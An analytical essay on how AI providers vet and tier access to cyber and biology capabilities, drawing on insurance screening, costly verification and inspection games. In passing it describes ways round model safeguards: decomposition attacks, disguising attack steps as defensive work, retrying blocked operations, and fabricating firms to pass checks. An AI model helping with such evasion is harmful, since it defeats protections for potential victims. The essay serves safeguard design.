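The conditions for the specialised GPT‑Rosalind model are similar. OpenAI's *Request access* asks for research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and strict control over who can use the model. The person who submits the form also shows a government ID. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is a separate route for selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI assesses these institutions on biosafety, security and intended use, and the program's models still block help with weapons. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applicants for free use of GPT‑Rosalind to explain how their project would make society more resilient. This question concerns the project's benefit more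 than the applicant's honesty.

In these programmes, the person who applies must provide individual proof, but an organisation can vouch for most other users. OpenAI checks the applicant and the organisation, then makes the organisation responsible for its other staff. Feldman and colleagues would let the institution handle individual checks too. One precedent they cite, the US programme for dangerous pathogens, is stricter. Laboratories control daily access, but the federal government also carries out a security assessment of each individual.

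Anthropic has described its biology programme in less detail. In August, *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was working with the US government on access for life-science professionals and had enrolled its first participants. Anthropic says only that the organisations now in its Life Sciences Verification Program have been vetted. Its general plan for scientists shows how vouching could work within a laboratory. Anthropic verifies the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the lab, who can then add the other researchers. When it was announced, that plan did not give access to the restricted biology abilities.

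An applicant's affiliation can be genuine even if a provider shouldn't help with the research. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases in which Anthropic banned accounts. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for research on making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Another application came from a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities, the sort of institution that could easily meet a requirement for biosafety controls.

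A letter from either institution could have been genuine. Anthropic accepts that research like the chikungunya project can lead to vaccines and treatments, and it withheld the institutions' names, so outsiders can't judge whether anyone meant harm. Vouching can confirm that a project is an institution's real work, but the provider still has to decide whether to help with it. A front institution set up by a government would also vouch for anyone it was told to. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that weakness and the risk from a malicious researcher with a real post.

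### When an honest purpose changes

An applicant can describe its purpose truthfully and later need the model for something else. A company approved to test its own systems may take on a client who wants its systems tested too. A laboratory approved for influenza diagnostics may start a project on how the virus spreads. In both cases, the provider based its approval on evidence about different work.

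Anthropic requires a company to get separate approval for each service it offers clients. The company has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a named officer has to sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and it can remove a company that serves clients without approval. OpenAI limits biology customers to the activities in their approved application and requires them to report material changes. Failing to report a material change is a serious breach of contract, even if the new work is harmless.

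Users who care only about their access will report a change if reporting costs them less than hiding it. Suppose a laboratory values a year's access at $10,000, or $200 for each of 50 working weeks. If the provider suspends access for a two-week review, reporting costs the laboratory $400. If hiding the change carries a 5% chance of being found out and losing the whole $10,000, it costs $500 on average, so the laboratory reports. If the review takes three weeks, reporting costs $600, and hiding the change is cheaper.

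The provider can avoid this by letting the approved work continue while it reviews the new project. Similarly, Anthropic lets a Defense Access member keep its existing access while its application for a higher tier is pending.

Applicants can also avoid reporting changes by describing their purpose so broadly that no new project counts as a change. An honest laboratory may do this just to save paperwork, but the provider then loses the detail that makes a stated purpose useful. The provider could ask for a precise account of current work and a short list of likely next projects. Applicants would then have fewer changes to report, and the provider would still notice if an influenza laboratory started asking about poxviruses.

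Evidence of purpose also goes out of date. Anthropic allows for this by asking applicants for a recent CVE credit or a client document from the last 12 months, and a provider could ask for new evidence every year. A yearly check would identify laboratories that had changed projects and firms that had stopped testing. It would rarely identify an approved tester who had decided to break into systems for money, because he would still have his certificates and satisfied clients. The provider would have to look at what he does with the model to discover that.

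## Setting access tiers that applicants sort themselves into

The evidence a provider needs depends on how much access it gives, so a provider with several tiers can ask for little at the lowest and more at the others. An applicant's choice of tier may also reveal something about them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced its three tiers as a way for security teams to apply for the level that best suits their work.

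### The insurer's menu

In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how such menus sort people. In their model, insurers compete for customers without knowing which are careful and which are reckless.

Suppose each driver has $10,000 and would lose $5,100 of it in an accident. A careful driver has a 20% chance of an accident and a reckless one has a 50% chance. If insurers charge just enough to pay claims, full cover costs $1,020 for a careful driver and $2,550 for a reckless one. But if an insurer sells full cover for $1,020 to anyone who says they are careful, reckless drivers will buy it too, and the insurer will lose money.

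The insurer can prevent this by limiting how much of the loss the cheap policy covers. Suppose drivers dislike risk, with satisfaction rising as the square root of their money. If the cheap policy repays only 11% of the loss, a reckless driver is slightly better off paying $2,550 for full cover, while a careful driver prefers the cheap policy. Careful drivers lose from this sorting because they would buy full cover at a rate based on their own risk, but nobody will sell it to them.

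An insurer doesn't mind serving reckless drivers who pay enough, but nothing a provider gains from serving an attacker could make up for the harm. The provider would therefore rather the attacker took neither tier or, if it can't keep him out, the lower one, where he can do less damage.

### The conditions a menu has to meet

Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of the lower and upper tiers to an honest firm, and C₁ and C₂ what each tier costs it in evidence and conditions. Lower-case letters stand for the same quantities for an attacker. A menu that gives the firm the upper tier and keeps the attacker out has to meet four constraints:

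- Firm's participation: V₂ − C₂ ≥ 0, so the upper tier is worth having.
- Firm's incentive: V₂ − C₂ ≥ V₁ − C₁, so the firm prefers the upper tier to the lower.
- Attacker's incentive: v₁ − c₁ ≥ v₂ − c₂, so the attacker prefers the lower tier to the upper.
- Attacker's participation, reversed: v₁ − c₁ ≤ 0, so he prefers no access to the lower tier.

A constraint binds when it holds with nothing to spare, so that the provider can't relax its demands any further. If attackers value the upper tier most, the one that binds there is the attacker's incentive constraint, which rearranges to:

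c₂ − c₁ ≥ v₂ − v₁

To keep attackers from choosing the upper tier, its extra cost must be at least as large as their extra gain from it. This is the binding constraint, just as the binding constraint in the insurance market is keeping reckless drivers from buying the policy meant for careful drivers.

The penetration-testing firm in the earlier example valued access at $10,000, and the criminal gang valued it at $500,000. Suppose the upper tier is worth those amounts, and the lower tier is worth $2,000 to the firm and $60,000 to the gang. Moving up is then worth $8,000 to the firm and $440,000 to the gang, so for only the firm to move up, the extra demands must cost the gang at least 55 times as much as the firm. As before, a fee doesn't help, since above $8,000 only the gang would move up.

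Documents that cost 60 times as much to fake as to show can be just enough to make the firm choose the upper tier and the gang the lower one. For example, the lower tier might require documents that cost the firm $500 and the gang $30,000, and the upper tier might require additional documents that cost them $7,500 and $450,000. After document costs, the firm gains $2,000 from the upper tier and $1,500 from the lower, so it chooses the upper. The gang gains $20,000 from the upper tier and $30,000 from the lower, so it chooses the lower. To keep the gang out of both tiers, the provider would have to slightly more than double the lower tier's document requirements, which would raise costs for every honest applicant who wanted only basic access.

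Adding a lower tier makes the upper one slightly harder to protect in this example. The documents must cost the gang 55 times as much as they cost the firm, up from 50 times with only the upper tier. The ratio rises because the lower tier gives the firm 20% of the upper tier's value and the gang only 12%, so the firm is less willing to meet further demands. But a defender who needs only the lower tier avoids $7,500 of paperwork, and most defenders may need only that tier.

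Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that competition can undermine a menu. If fewer than about 7% of the drivers in the example are reckless, an insurer can offer everyone full cover at the average price, and the careful drivers will prefer it to their small policy. But a rival can then attract the careful drivers with slightly less cover at a lower price, so the full-cover offer doesn't last either. The market may therefore have no stable set of policies.

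Probably far fewer than 7% of applicants for restricted access are malicious, so honest applicants bear nearly all the burden of sorting. A rival developer could attract them by asking less of its applicants. A car insurer that did the same would have to pay for accidents caused by any reckless drivers it attracted, but most of the harm from a developer's malicious users would fall on other people.

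### The tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares the two companies' cyber tiers in late 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Approved users | Target wait | Models with fewer blocks or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer | The same, with fewer blocks |
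| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set | The same, with the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | No limit stated | None stated | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | No limit stated | None stated | Those, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models and GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and changes how much its safeguards block. Even under Red Team Access, the safeguards block deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Specialized Access is for organisations with permission to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

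OpenAI varies the models by tier as well. For Daybreak Blue users, its newer models usually keep their standard safeguards. OpenAI makes an exception for GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models when a Blue user works in an organisation approved for Red. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval on top of Red, so OpenAI in effect has three levels too. Holding back the newest models makes sense if attackers can already download something close to the older ones.

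*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes limiting identified users in its middle tier to models below the frontier. If the people defending a hospital's systems fell into that tier, they would have to use a weaker model than the one available to testers authorized to attack those systems.

Neither company relies much on the applicant's choice of tier. An organisation that asks Anthropic for Red Team Access gets Defense Access during the review if it qualifies, and keeps it if the larger request fails. It therefore loses little by asking for too much, though the conditions that apply later give it a reason to ask for less. Red Team Access requires background checks and company-controlled devices, and Anthropic counts every administrator in its developer console towards the 75-user limit. If an organisation exceeds the limit in the console, all its workspaces lose access until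 it is back within the limit.

A hospital that only investigates malware has little reason to take on the burdens of an upper tier, so letting applicants choose a tier sorts the honest ones by the work they do and keeps the number of people in the upper tiers small. A gang that wants to build exploits does have a reason to take on those burdens, so reviewers still need evidence to tell malicious applicants from honest ones. For Specialized Access, Anthropic also asks applicants to list the work they can't do with Red Team Access, which means they have to show a need as well as good intentions.

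### How much an attacker gains from the lower tier

Anthropic tested what Claude Opus 5.5 could do under the safeguards of each of its access tiers. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times per tier, for a total of 50 trials in each.

| Access | Trials that safeguards blocked | Successes |
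|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) also reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68% with Red Team Access. On these challenges, Specialized Access would therefore give an attacker almost no advantage over Red Team Access. Its extra value presumably lies in work that the benchmark doesn't cover.

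Four successes are about 12% of 34. If an attacker's gain from a tier were proportional to the number of successes on these tasks, Defense Access would be worth about $59,000 to a gang that valued Red Team Access at $500,000. Fabricating a firm for $30,000 would pay only if the gang had at least a 51% chance of approval, compared with 6% for Red Team Access. If H also fell in proportion, from $1 million to about $118,000, the rejection threshold at B = $10,000 would rise from 1% to nearly 8%. Anthropic could therefore accept weaker evidence for Defense Access, which it already does.

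The 12% is rough, though. Even if the trials were independent, the true ratio could plausibly be from 5% to 31%. The trials were probably not independent, because the model tried each challenge five times, so all four successes may have come from one challenge whose steps happened to look defensive.

A real attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt with Defense Access had an independent 8% chance of success, 14 attempts would give him about the same chance of succeeding at least once as one attempt with Red Team Access. Repeated blocks might draw attention to his account, and more attempts wouldn't help if the safeguards always blocked the same step. But he could disguise that step as defensive work, and a standard benchmark run may not test for this.

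Counting only complete successes also leaves out partial help. If the safeguards stop an operation at its last stage, the attacker already has the results of the earlier stages and may finish the job with an open-weight model. But if an open-weight model could have completed three of the 50 trials alone, Defense Access would add only one success and Red Team Access 31, and the ratio would fall to 3%. The test covered only Opus 5.5, while every tier also includes Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable family for cyber work.

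OpenAI published a similar comparison in August, reported in The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as developing chains of exploits, with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is available only with Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. These percentages count completed requests rather than successful attacks, and the last one comes from a different model. Still, they suggest that Blue gives an attacker very little help with this kind of work. An honest exploit developer also gains almost nothing from Blue and has to apply for Red.

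### Conditions that burden attackers more

A provider can also attach conditions that reduce what an attacker gains from a tier while preserving most of the tier's value to the firm. Suppose retained logs let the provider end the gang's access after 30 weeks instead of 50. At $10,000 a week, the gang loses $200,000 over those 20 weeks. If the firm spends $1,000 to get its clients' consent, the condition costs the gang 200 times as much as it costs the firm, well above the ratio of 55 that the upper tier needed.

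The advantage is smaller if the gang earns most of its money in the first week, or if the firm's clients refuse to let anyone keep their data. Both companies therefore allow zero data retention in some cases. OpenAI handles it separately from Daybreak approval. Its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that API projects without retention generally also need a feature called Private Safety Processing. An attacker would especially want an exemption, so the provider needs stronger evidence before granting one.

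A rule that limits users to systems they own would still let a hospital's security team do its work. It would rule out most of what a criminal gang wants to do, because the gang's targets belong to other people. However, the model often can't verify who owns a server, so an attacker may break the rule. A security testing firm that follows the rule couldn't use the model for its business, because its clients own the systems it tests.

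Anthropic lets such a firm apply to run a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. It also considers defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI doesn't allow customer-facing use under Daybreak and refers firms that want it to a separate partner programme.

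Limits on named users mainly hinder people who want to share or sell access, and don't affect a gang that needs only one operator. In Anthropic's two upper tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. This barely affects a firm with 40 testers, but a firm with 200 has to choose among them.

OpenAI requires applicants for GPT-6 Cyber to list the network addresses they will use. An office can do this in a few minutes, though a tester who travels has to route his work through the office. Attackers often switch addresses to hide, and a fixed address would link their requests together. But a patient impostor can meet the requirement for a few dollars a month by renting a server in his false firm's name.

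### When an ordeal drives away the wrong people

Some requirements only make access unpleasant to get, without giving the provider any information or protection. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) why a government might deliberately impose such an ordeal when it wants to help poor people but can't easily verify who is poor. Suppose it offers $60 to anyone who queues for five hours. Someone who could earn $8 an hour joins the queue because they give up only $40 in wages, while someone who could earn $30 an hour would give up $150 and so stays away.

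The hours in the queue are wasted, so the ordeal is worthwhile only if keeping out the better-off saves more than the poor lose by waiting. The ordeal also has to bother the people the government wants to exclude more than the people it wants to help.

Waiting doesn't have that effect in the access example. A two-week delay is 4% of a 50-week year, so it costs the firm $400 and the gang $20,000. Both lose the same share of what access is worth to them, and neither gives up. If timing matters, the delay may hurt honest applicants more. A hospital that has just found an intruder needs help that day, while a gang can apply months before it plans to attack. Anthropic reduces this problem by granting Defense Access while an applicant waits for a higher tier.

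A tedious form can make the applicant pool worse by driving away honest applicants but not attackers. Suppose an application takes 20 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, or $3,000. A firm that values the lower tier at $2,000 won't apply, but a gang that values it at $60,000 will. If the form drove away half of the 100,000 honest applicants and none of the ten attackers, the share of malicious applicants would roughly double. With a benefit per honest applicant of B = $1,000, society would lose $50 million of honest work without preventing any harm.

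*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, includes "low-maturity critical actors" among the defenders it is meant to reach. These organisations are important but have weak security, so they may lack the staff to set up phishing-resistant logins or replace their API keys every week. Such controls aren't pure ordeals, because they protect accounts from theft, but they can still drive these organisations away.

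A provider could help these organisations meet the requirements, or send them patches and alerts instead of giving them direct access. *Asymmetry by Design* distinguishes between promoting access, managing it and denying it by default. A programme that only manages access will tend to favour defenders who are already well organised.

### Matching verification to the content

The companies' tiers group together many kinds of work. Wybitul proposed finer tiers, with the provider sorting the model's outputs by subject and risk and setting a verification requirement for each category. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic information, users who want protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR must verify their identity, and users who ask about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.

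When the model writes an answer, the system identifies the answer's category and checks whether the user has the matching credential. If not, the system can refuse and tell the user how to qualify. In borderline cases, it might answer but keep more detailed logs.

Wybitul wanted to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful question into ordinary-looking ones. A model may refuse to explain how to help a virus evade the immune system but readily answer a question about which surface proteins antibodies recognise. If the model refuses these ordinary-looking questions too, except from verified users, clever wording alone won't get someone an answer.

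He acknowledged several difficulties. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs, so no category can isolate it. Classifiers will sometimes put a harmless answer in a restricted category, and some users will find the credentials too hard to get.

He replies that a provider can start by requiring verification only for questions it would otherwise refuse. Honest users then lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal, and those who verify benefit. Restricting answers that are now freely available would make some users worse off, and he suggests measuring this effect through a partial rollout. Even if the system required verification for every pathogen question, he estimates that it would affect 0.85% of queries, not far above the roughly 0.5% that one existing set of classifiers refuses by mistake.

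Wybitul argues that the gentler version need not reduce safety if verification deters the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That may not be enough for biology, where the provider should reject anyone with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of being malicious at H = $1 billion. A biosafety certificate may not lower the risk that far, because a microbiologist with bad intentions can hold a genuine one. If a single certificate opens every high-risk category, he also gets all the pieces of a decomposition attack at once. Separate approval for each category would limit what he could learn, but a vaccine researcher would have to apply repeatedly.

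Building the system is also difficult. Training a separate model for each set of permissions would be robust, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of models. Wybitul suggests storing sensitive knowledge in separate modules inside one model, so that a user can't reach that knowledge without activating its module, but nobody had tested this when he wrote. Ordinary classifiers are available now, but an attacker can exploit one that is much less capable than the model it monitors.

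*BioFirewall* (2026) describes working code for a similar idea in biological design. The software assigns each design a risk verdict, then looks up the verdict and the user's access tier in a fixed table. No tier can unlock a design marked for refusal. But the software only provides a place to connect a credential check, and no authority yet supplies the credentials, so someone still has to establish who deserves each tier, which is much harder than writing the table.

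Anthropic already separates access by subject, though not by question. Approval for its cyber programme leaves its biology safeguards in place, so a criminal who passes as a penetration tester doesn't also get help with pathogens.

### Formal models of access tiers

No published model seems to combine honest and malicious users with a menu of AI access tiers. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models a screening game in which applicants can manipulate what the screener sees, but these applicants use AI to apply for something else rather than applying for access to AI.

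*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models access tiers to study competition. A provider sells a baseline model and keeps a better one for selected customers. In the paper, τ represents the additional tier and equals 0 when there is only one model, while κ is the share of paying customers excluded from the better one. When both are above zero, the provider can earn extra profit from scarcity, and competition among baseline models doesn't erode it. The profit lasts as long as the provider chooses not to release the better model. The paper shows only that the provider has a private incentive to withhold it.

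No one in that model is malicious, yet the provider still has a reason to restrict access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes a similar point about security companies, whose competitive position now depends partly on which models they can use. A provider that gives too little weight to harm to others might admit too many people, but if exclusivity is profitable enough, it might admit too few. An outsider can't tell from strict entry requirements alone whether the provider set them to stop attackers or to keep the upper tier scarce.

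## Deciding whom to inspect, and how often

A provider can check an applicant's claims before approval and a user's conduct afterwards. Each check takes staff time, and nearly everyone checked will turn out to be honest, so the provider has to leave most claims and logs unchecked.

### Claims that deserve a manual review

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers an investor who can learn a firm's profits only by paying for an audit. The firm's owner gains by understating those profits, so the investor never needs to audit a high report. In the simplest version, the best contract works like a loan. The owner pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits only when the owner says he can't pay.

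Applicants for restricted access gain by overstating their qualifications, so reviewers should check the claims that would win an applicant more access. They can readily believe a firm that says it does no exploit research, but they should check more carefully when a firm says that it tests power grids or that its clients forbid anyone to keep their data.

The stakes determine how suspicious an application must be to justify a close review. Suppose, as before, that a review costs $200 and that reviewers reject 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones. With B = $10,000 and H = $1 million, a review is better than immediate approval if the applicant's chance of being malicious is above about 0.08%, and better than immediate rejection if that chance is below about 8.5%. With B = $1,000 and the same H, the range is about 0.03% to 0.74%. The flagged applicants in the earlier example have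 a 0.47% chance of being malicious, which is inside both ranges. An applicant the provider knows nothing about has a 0.01% chance, which is below both.

If H were $10 million, the lower limit at B = $10,000 would drop just below 0.01%, and every applicant would be worth reviewing. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth, in collaboration with the US government.

A provider may also have fewer places than suitable applicants. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study a principal who gives one object to one of several agents, can't charge for it, and can check an agent's claim at a cost. Under the best rule, the principal chooses a favoured agent and a threshold. If everyone else claims a value below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the object and the principal checks nobody. Otherwise, the principal checks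 whoever made the highest claim and gives them the object only if the claim is true.

Suppose three firms want the last place in a pilot programme. The provider favours one of them, a hospital network it already knows, and sets a threshold of $50,000. If the other two claim that their work would be worth $30,000 and $45,000, the hospital network gets the place unchecked. If one of them claims $80,000 and nobody claims more, the provider checks that claim. A firm whose work is worth $30,000 gains nothing by claiming $80,000, because the check would expose it. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, give a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best. They also show that the principal loses nothing by using rules that give an agent no reason to lie, even if it knows what the others have claimed.

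A favoured applicant who skips the check is a risk if he might be malicious. Most access also isn't scarce in this way. The threshold is still useful because it directs reviewers to claims that could change the decision.

Checking after the award works less well when the penalty for lying is limited. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) shows that the best rule for a large number of candidates is to shortlist everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then pick from the list at random. Candidates below the threshold need some chance of winning honestly, or they would lie. If the penalty takes away 80% of the prize's value, a liar who wins and is caught keeps 20%, so a candidate who admits to being below the threshold needs at least a fifth of the chance that the others get. An attacker who takes what he wants from the model on the first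 day loses almost nothing when the provider discovers his lie. To keep him honest, the provider would have to approve self-confessed attackers nearly as often as everyone else, so it has to monitor what people do with their access instead.

### The inspection game

Suppose each approved malicious user decides once whether to misuse the model, and the provider decides whether to inspect him without knowing what he chose. If he misuses it and is not inspected, he gains g. If the provider catches him, he gains nothing from the misuse and suffers a loss F from losing clients, paying legal costs and losing future access. An inspection costs the provider k and, we assume for now, always catches misuse in time to prevent the harm H.

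| | Provider inspects | Provider does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user misuses | User loses F, provider pays k | User gains g, victims lose H |
| Malicious user holds back | Provider pays k | Nothing happens |

No fixed pair of choices by the provider and malicious users is stable. If the provider always inspected, malicious users would hold back and the inspections would be wasted. If it then stopped inspecting, those users would start misusing the model, and inspection would become worthwhile again. The game is stable only when each side varies its behaviour unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with no better choice.

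If the provider inspects a share r of users, misuse is worth (1 − r)g − rF to a malicious user on average. He is indifferent when this is zero:

r = g / (g + F)

With g = $10,000 and F = $40,000, that is 20%. He would always misuse the model at a lower rate and never at a higher one.

The provider can't see which users are malicious. If a share m of them are, and each misuses the model with probability s, inspecting a random user averts msH on average. The provider is indifferent when this equals the cost of inspecting:

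s = k / (mH)

Without an entry check, ten of the 100,000 users are malicious, so mH is $100 per user. If an inspection costs $20, malicious users misuse the model 20% of the time. The two rates are both 20% only because of the numbers in the example.

On average, two of the ten malicious users misuse the model, and the provider catches 0.4 of them. The other 1.6 do $1.6 million of harm, and 20,000 inspections cost $400,000, for a total loss of $2 million.

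### Why a heavier penalty doesn't reduce misuse

In the formulas, the user's gain and penalty affect only how often the provider inspects, and the provider's cost and the harm affect only how often the user misuses the model. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, applied this pattern to police and speeding drivers and concluded that raising the fine leaves the amount of speeding unchanged in equilibrium and makes the police enforce the limit less often.

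Drivers slow down when the fine first goes up. The police then find fewer offenders and turn to other work, and once drivers notice, they speed up again. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as if he were part of nature. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, but the chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many people speed.

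In the access example, raising F from $40,000 to $90,000 cuts the inspection rate from 20% to 10%. Two malicious users still misuse the model, but now 1.8 escape on average. The provider saves $200,000 on inspections, but the victims lose another $200,000, so the total stays at $2 million.

The same reasoning implies that a better entry check may not reduce misuse. The expected number of users who misuse the model is k/H times the number of users, or two in 100,000, and doesn't depend on m. If a better check cut the number of malicious users from ten to five, two would still be expected to misuse the model, because the provider would respond by tolerating more misuse from each of the five. Screening reduces misuse in this game only once fewer than two malicious users remain.

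Tsebelis advised changing the inspector's payoffs to reduce violations. If automation halved the cost of an inspection to $10, malicious users would misuse the model 10% of the time instead of 20%. If the provider counted only a quarter of H, because the rest falls on strangers, it would inspect as if mH were $25, and the misuse rate would be 80%. A law that made the provider pay for the whole harm would bring the rate back to 20%.

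He showed that the same rates emerge even if users aren't perfectly rational and just copy whatever has worked better lately. As evidence, he cited a review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found no firm proof that penalties deter. This support is indirect, as he said, because even a real but weak effect would be hard to find in crime data. The result also assumes that the provider can see how much misuse there is and adjust its inspections, which is doubtful when two users in 100,000 are responsible for all the misuse. A provider that never learns the misuse rate may keep inspecting at its old rate, and then a heavier penalty would deter misuse.

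### Committing to a rate

After the two-stage entry check, about 1.45 malicious users remain among 99,900, and mH falls to about $14.50, less than the $20 cost of an inspection. Inspecting a random account would lose money even if every malicious user misused the model, so a provider that decides case by case never inspects. The malicious users can work this out, so they all misuse the model.

The provider does better if it commits to inspecting 20% of users, whether or not each inspection seems worthwhile at the time. This costs $4 per user and deters the malicious ones. At exactly 20% they are indifferent, so a cautious provider would inspect 21% and pay $4.20 per user. The table gives expected totals for the original 100,000 applicants, excluding the cost of the entry check.

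| | Malicious users who misuse | Inspections | Harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry check, no commitment | 2 of 10 | $400,000 | $1.6 million | $2 million |
| No entry check, committed to 20% | None | $400,000 | None | $400,000 |
| Entry check, no commitment | All 1.45 | None | $1.45 million | $1.45 million |
| Entry check, committed to 20% | None | $400,000 | None | $400,000 |

Without an entry check, the provider inspects equally often whether or not it commits, but committing reduces the loss by $1.6 million. Commitment also makes penalties useful. With a penalty F of $90,000, a committed provider needs to inspect only 10% of users, which saves $200,000 without adding any harm.

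Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Inspection games*, a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes an inspector who leads by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Tsebelis had thought it made no difference if police moved first, because they would want to relax once drivers stopped speeding. Leadership assumes that the inspector has given up the freedom to relax. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove more generally that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides choose simultaneously.

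The provider therefore needs a way to commit itself to inspecting. It could hire reviewers for the year in advance. While salaried reviewers have spare time, another inspection costs almost nothing, so inspecting is worthwhile even when the expected harm is $14.50. The provider could also choose accounts at random, or pay an outside auditor to publish the number of inspections. The audit matters because users usually can't see whether anyone is reading their logs, so a provider could announce a 20% inspection rate, inspect only 2%, and save $360,000 until this was discovered.

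Users who can see inspections may be able to tell when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, such as an agency watching for thefts of nuclear material. The other side can count the visits. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules only while inspections remain.

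Suppose each user faces exactly one visible inspection in three months, and the gain and penalty are still $10,000 and $40,000. Under von Stengel's formula, the provider should inspect in the first month with probability 1/7. If it hasn't inspected by then, it should do so in the second month with probability 1/6, and otherwise in the third. A malicious user who waits for his inspection still has a 2/7 chance of getting at least one safe month afterwards. If the provider instead inspected each user with probability 1/3 every month, regardless of past inspections, the average number of inspections would be the same and no month would be safe.

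Fixed inspection dates sometimes work at least as well as random ones. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, model compliance as a condition that lasts until something breaks it, as when an organisation lets its security controls lapse. An inspector in a continuing relationship with the party it inspects can then obtain maximum compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and suspending inspections while that party admits to being out of compliance. Fixed intervals suit the controls that organisations attest to, such as background checks and managed devices, because a firm can't easily put them in place for one day and remove them the next. They don't suit checks for misuse of the model, because a single misuse takes minutes and a user who knew the date of the next inspection would pick another day.

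### Missed misuse and false accusations

Inspectors miss some misuse. If they recognise it only half the time, the provider has to inspect 40% of users to give a malicious one the same 20% chance of being caught. This raises the cost to $8 per user, which is still less than the $14.50 of harm it prevents. If inspectors recognise less than about 28% of misuse, deterrence costs more than it saves, and below 20% the provider couldn't deter anyone even by inspecting every user.

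An inspection that comes too late to prevent harm can still deter misuse. If staff read logs a month after the event, they prevent very little harm, but a user they catch loses the same $40,000 as one caught promptly. Late inspections are therefore almost as useful as prompt ones to a provider that commits to an inspection policy in advance, but nearly useless to one that decides case by case whether to inspect.

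Inspectors also accuse some honest people. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, so their interests partly align. Suppose one inspection in 1,000 ends with an honest user losing access worth $10,000. At a 20% inspection rate, this happens to about 20 people and adds $2 per user to the cost. If each of them also suffers the $40,000 penalty, it adds $10 instead, and the total cost of $14 per user nearly cancels the benefit. With the full penalty, inspection therefore costs more than it is worth if wrong accusations rise much above one per 1,000 inspections.

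*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies announced inspections that can raise false alarms. Under reasonable assumptions, the person being inspected complies. But if every malicious user complies, every alarm is false. The provider will be tempted to dismiss them all, and once users realise this, the penalty stops deterring them. The provider therefore has to commit to acting on alarms as well as to inspecting, even though it has good reason to think that the flagged user is innocent. Independent confirmation before any penalty and a way to appeal make this commitment easier to accept.

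### Attackers no penalty deters

According to the table, a committed provider would waste money on the entry check. Inspecting 20% of users costs $400,000 and deters all ten malicious ones, so checking applicants first would only take up staff time and turn away honest people. This holds only if the threat of a penalty deters everyone.

The criminal gang in the earlier example gains $500,000 from access, so if its penalty were also $40,000, the provider would have to inspect about 93% of users to deter it. No rate below 100% would deter a government operative who faces no penalty. Tsebelis notes, in discussing economic sanctions, that a country that gains more from breaking a rule than it loses to the penalty will break it every time. A gang that keeps the exploit it got on its first day is in the same position. Inspection only shortens such attackers' access, and only entry checks and the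 model's remaining safeguards hinder them.

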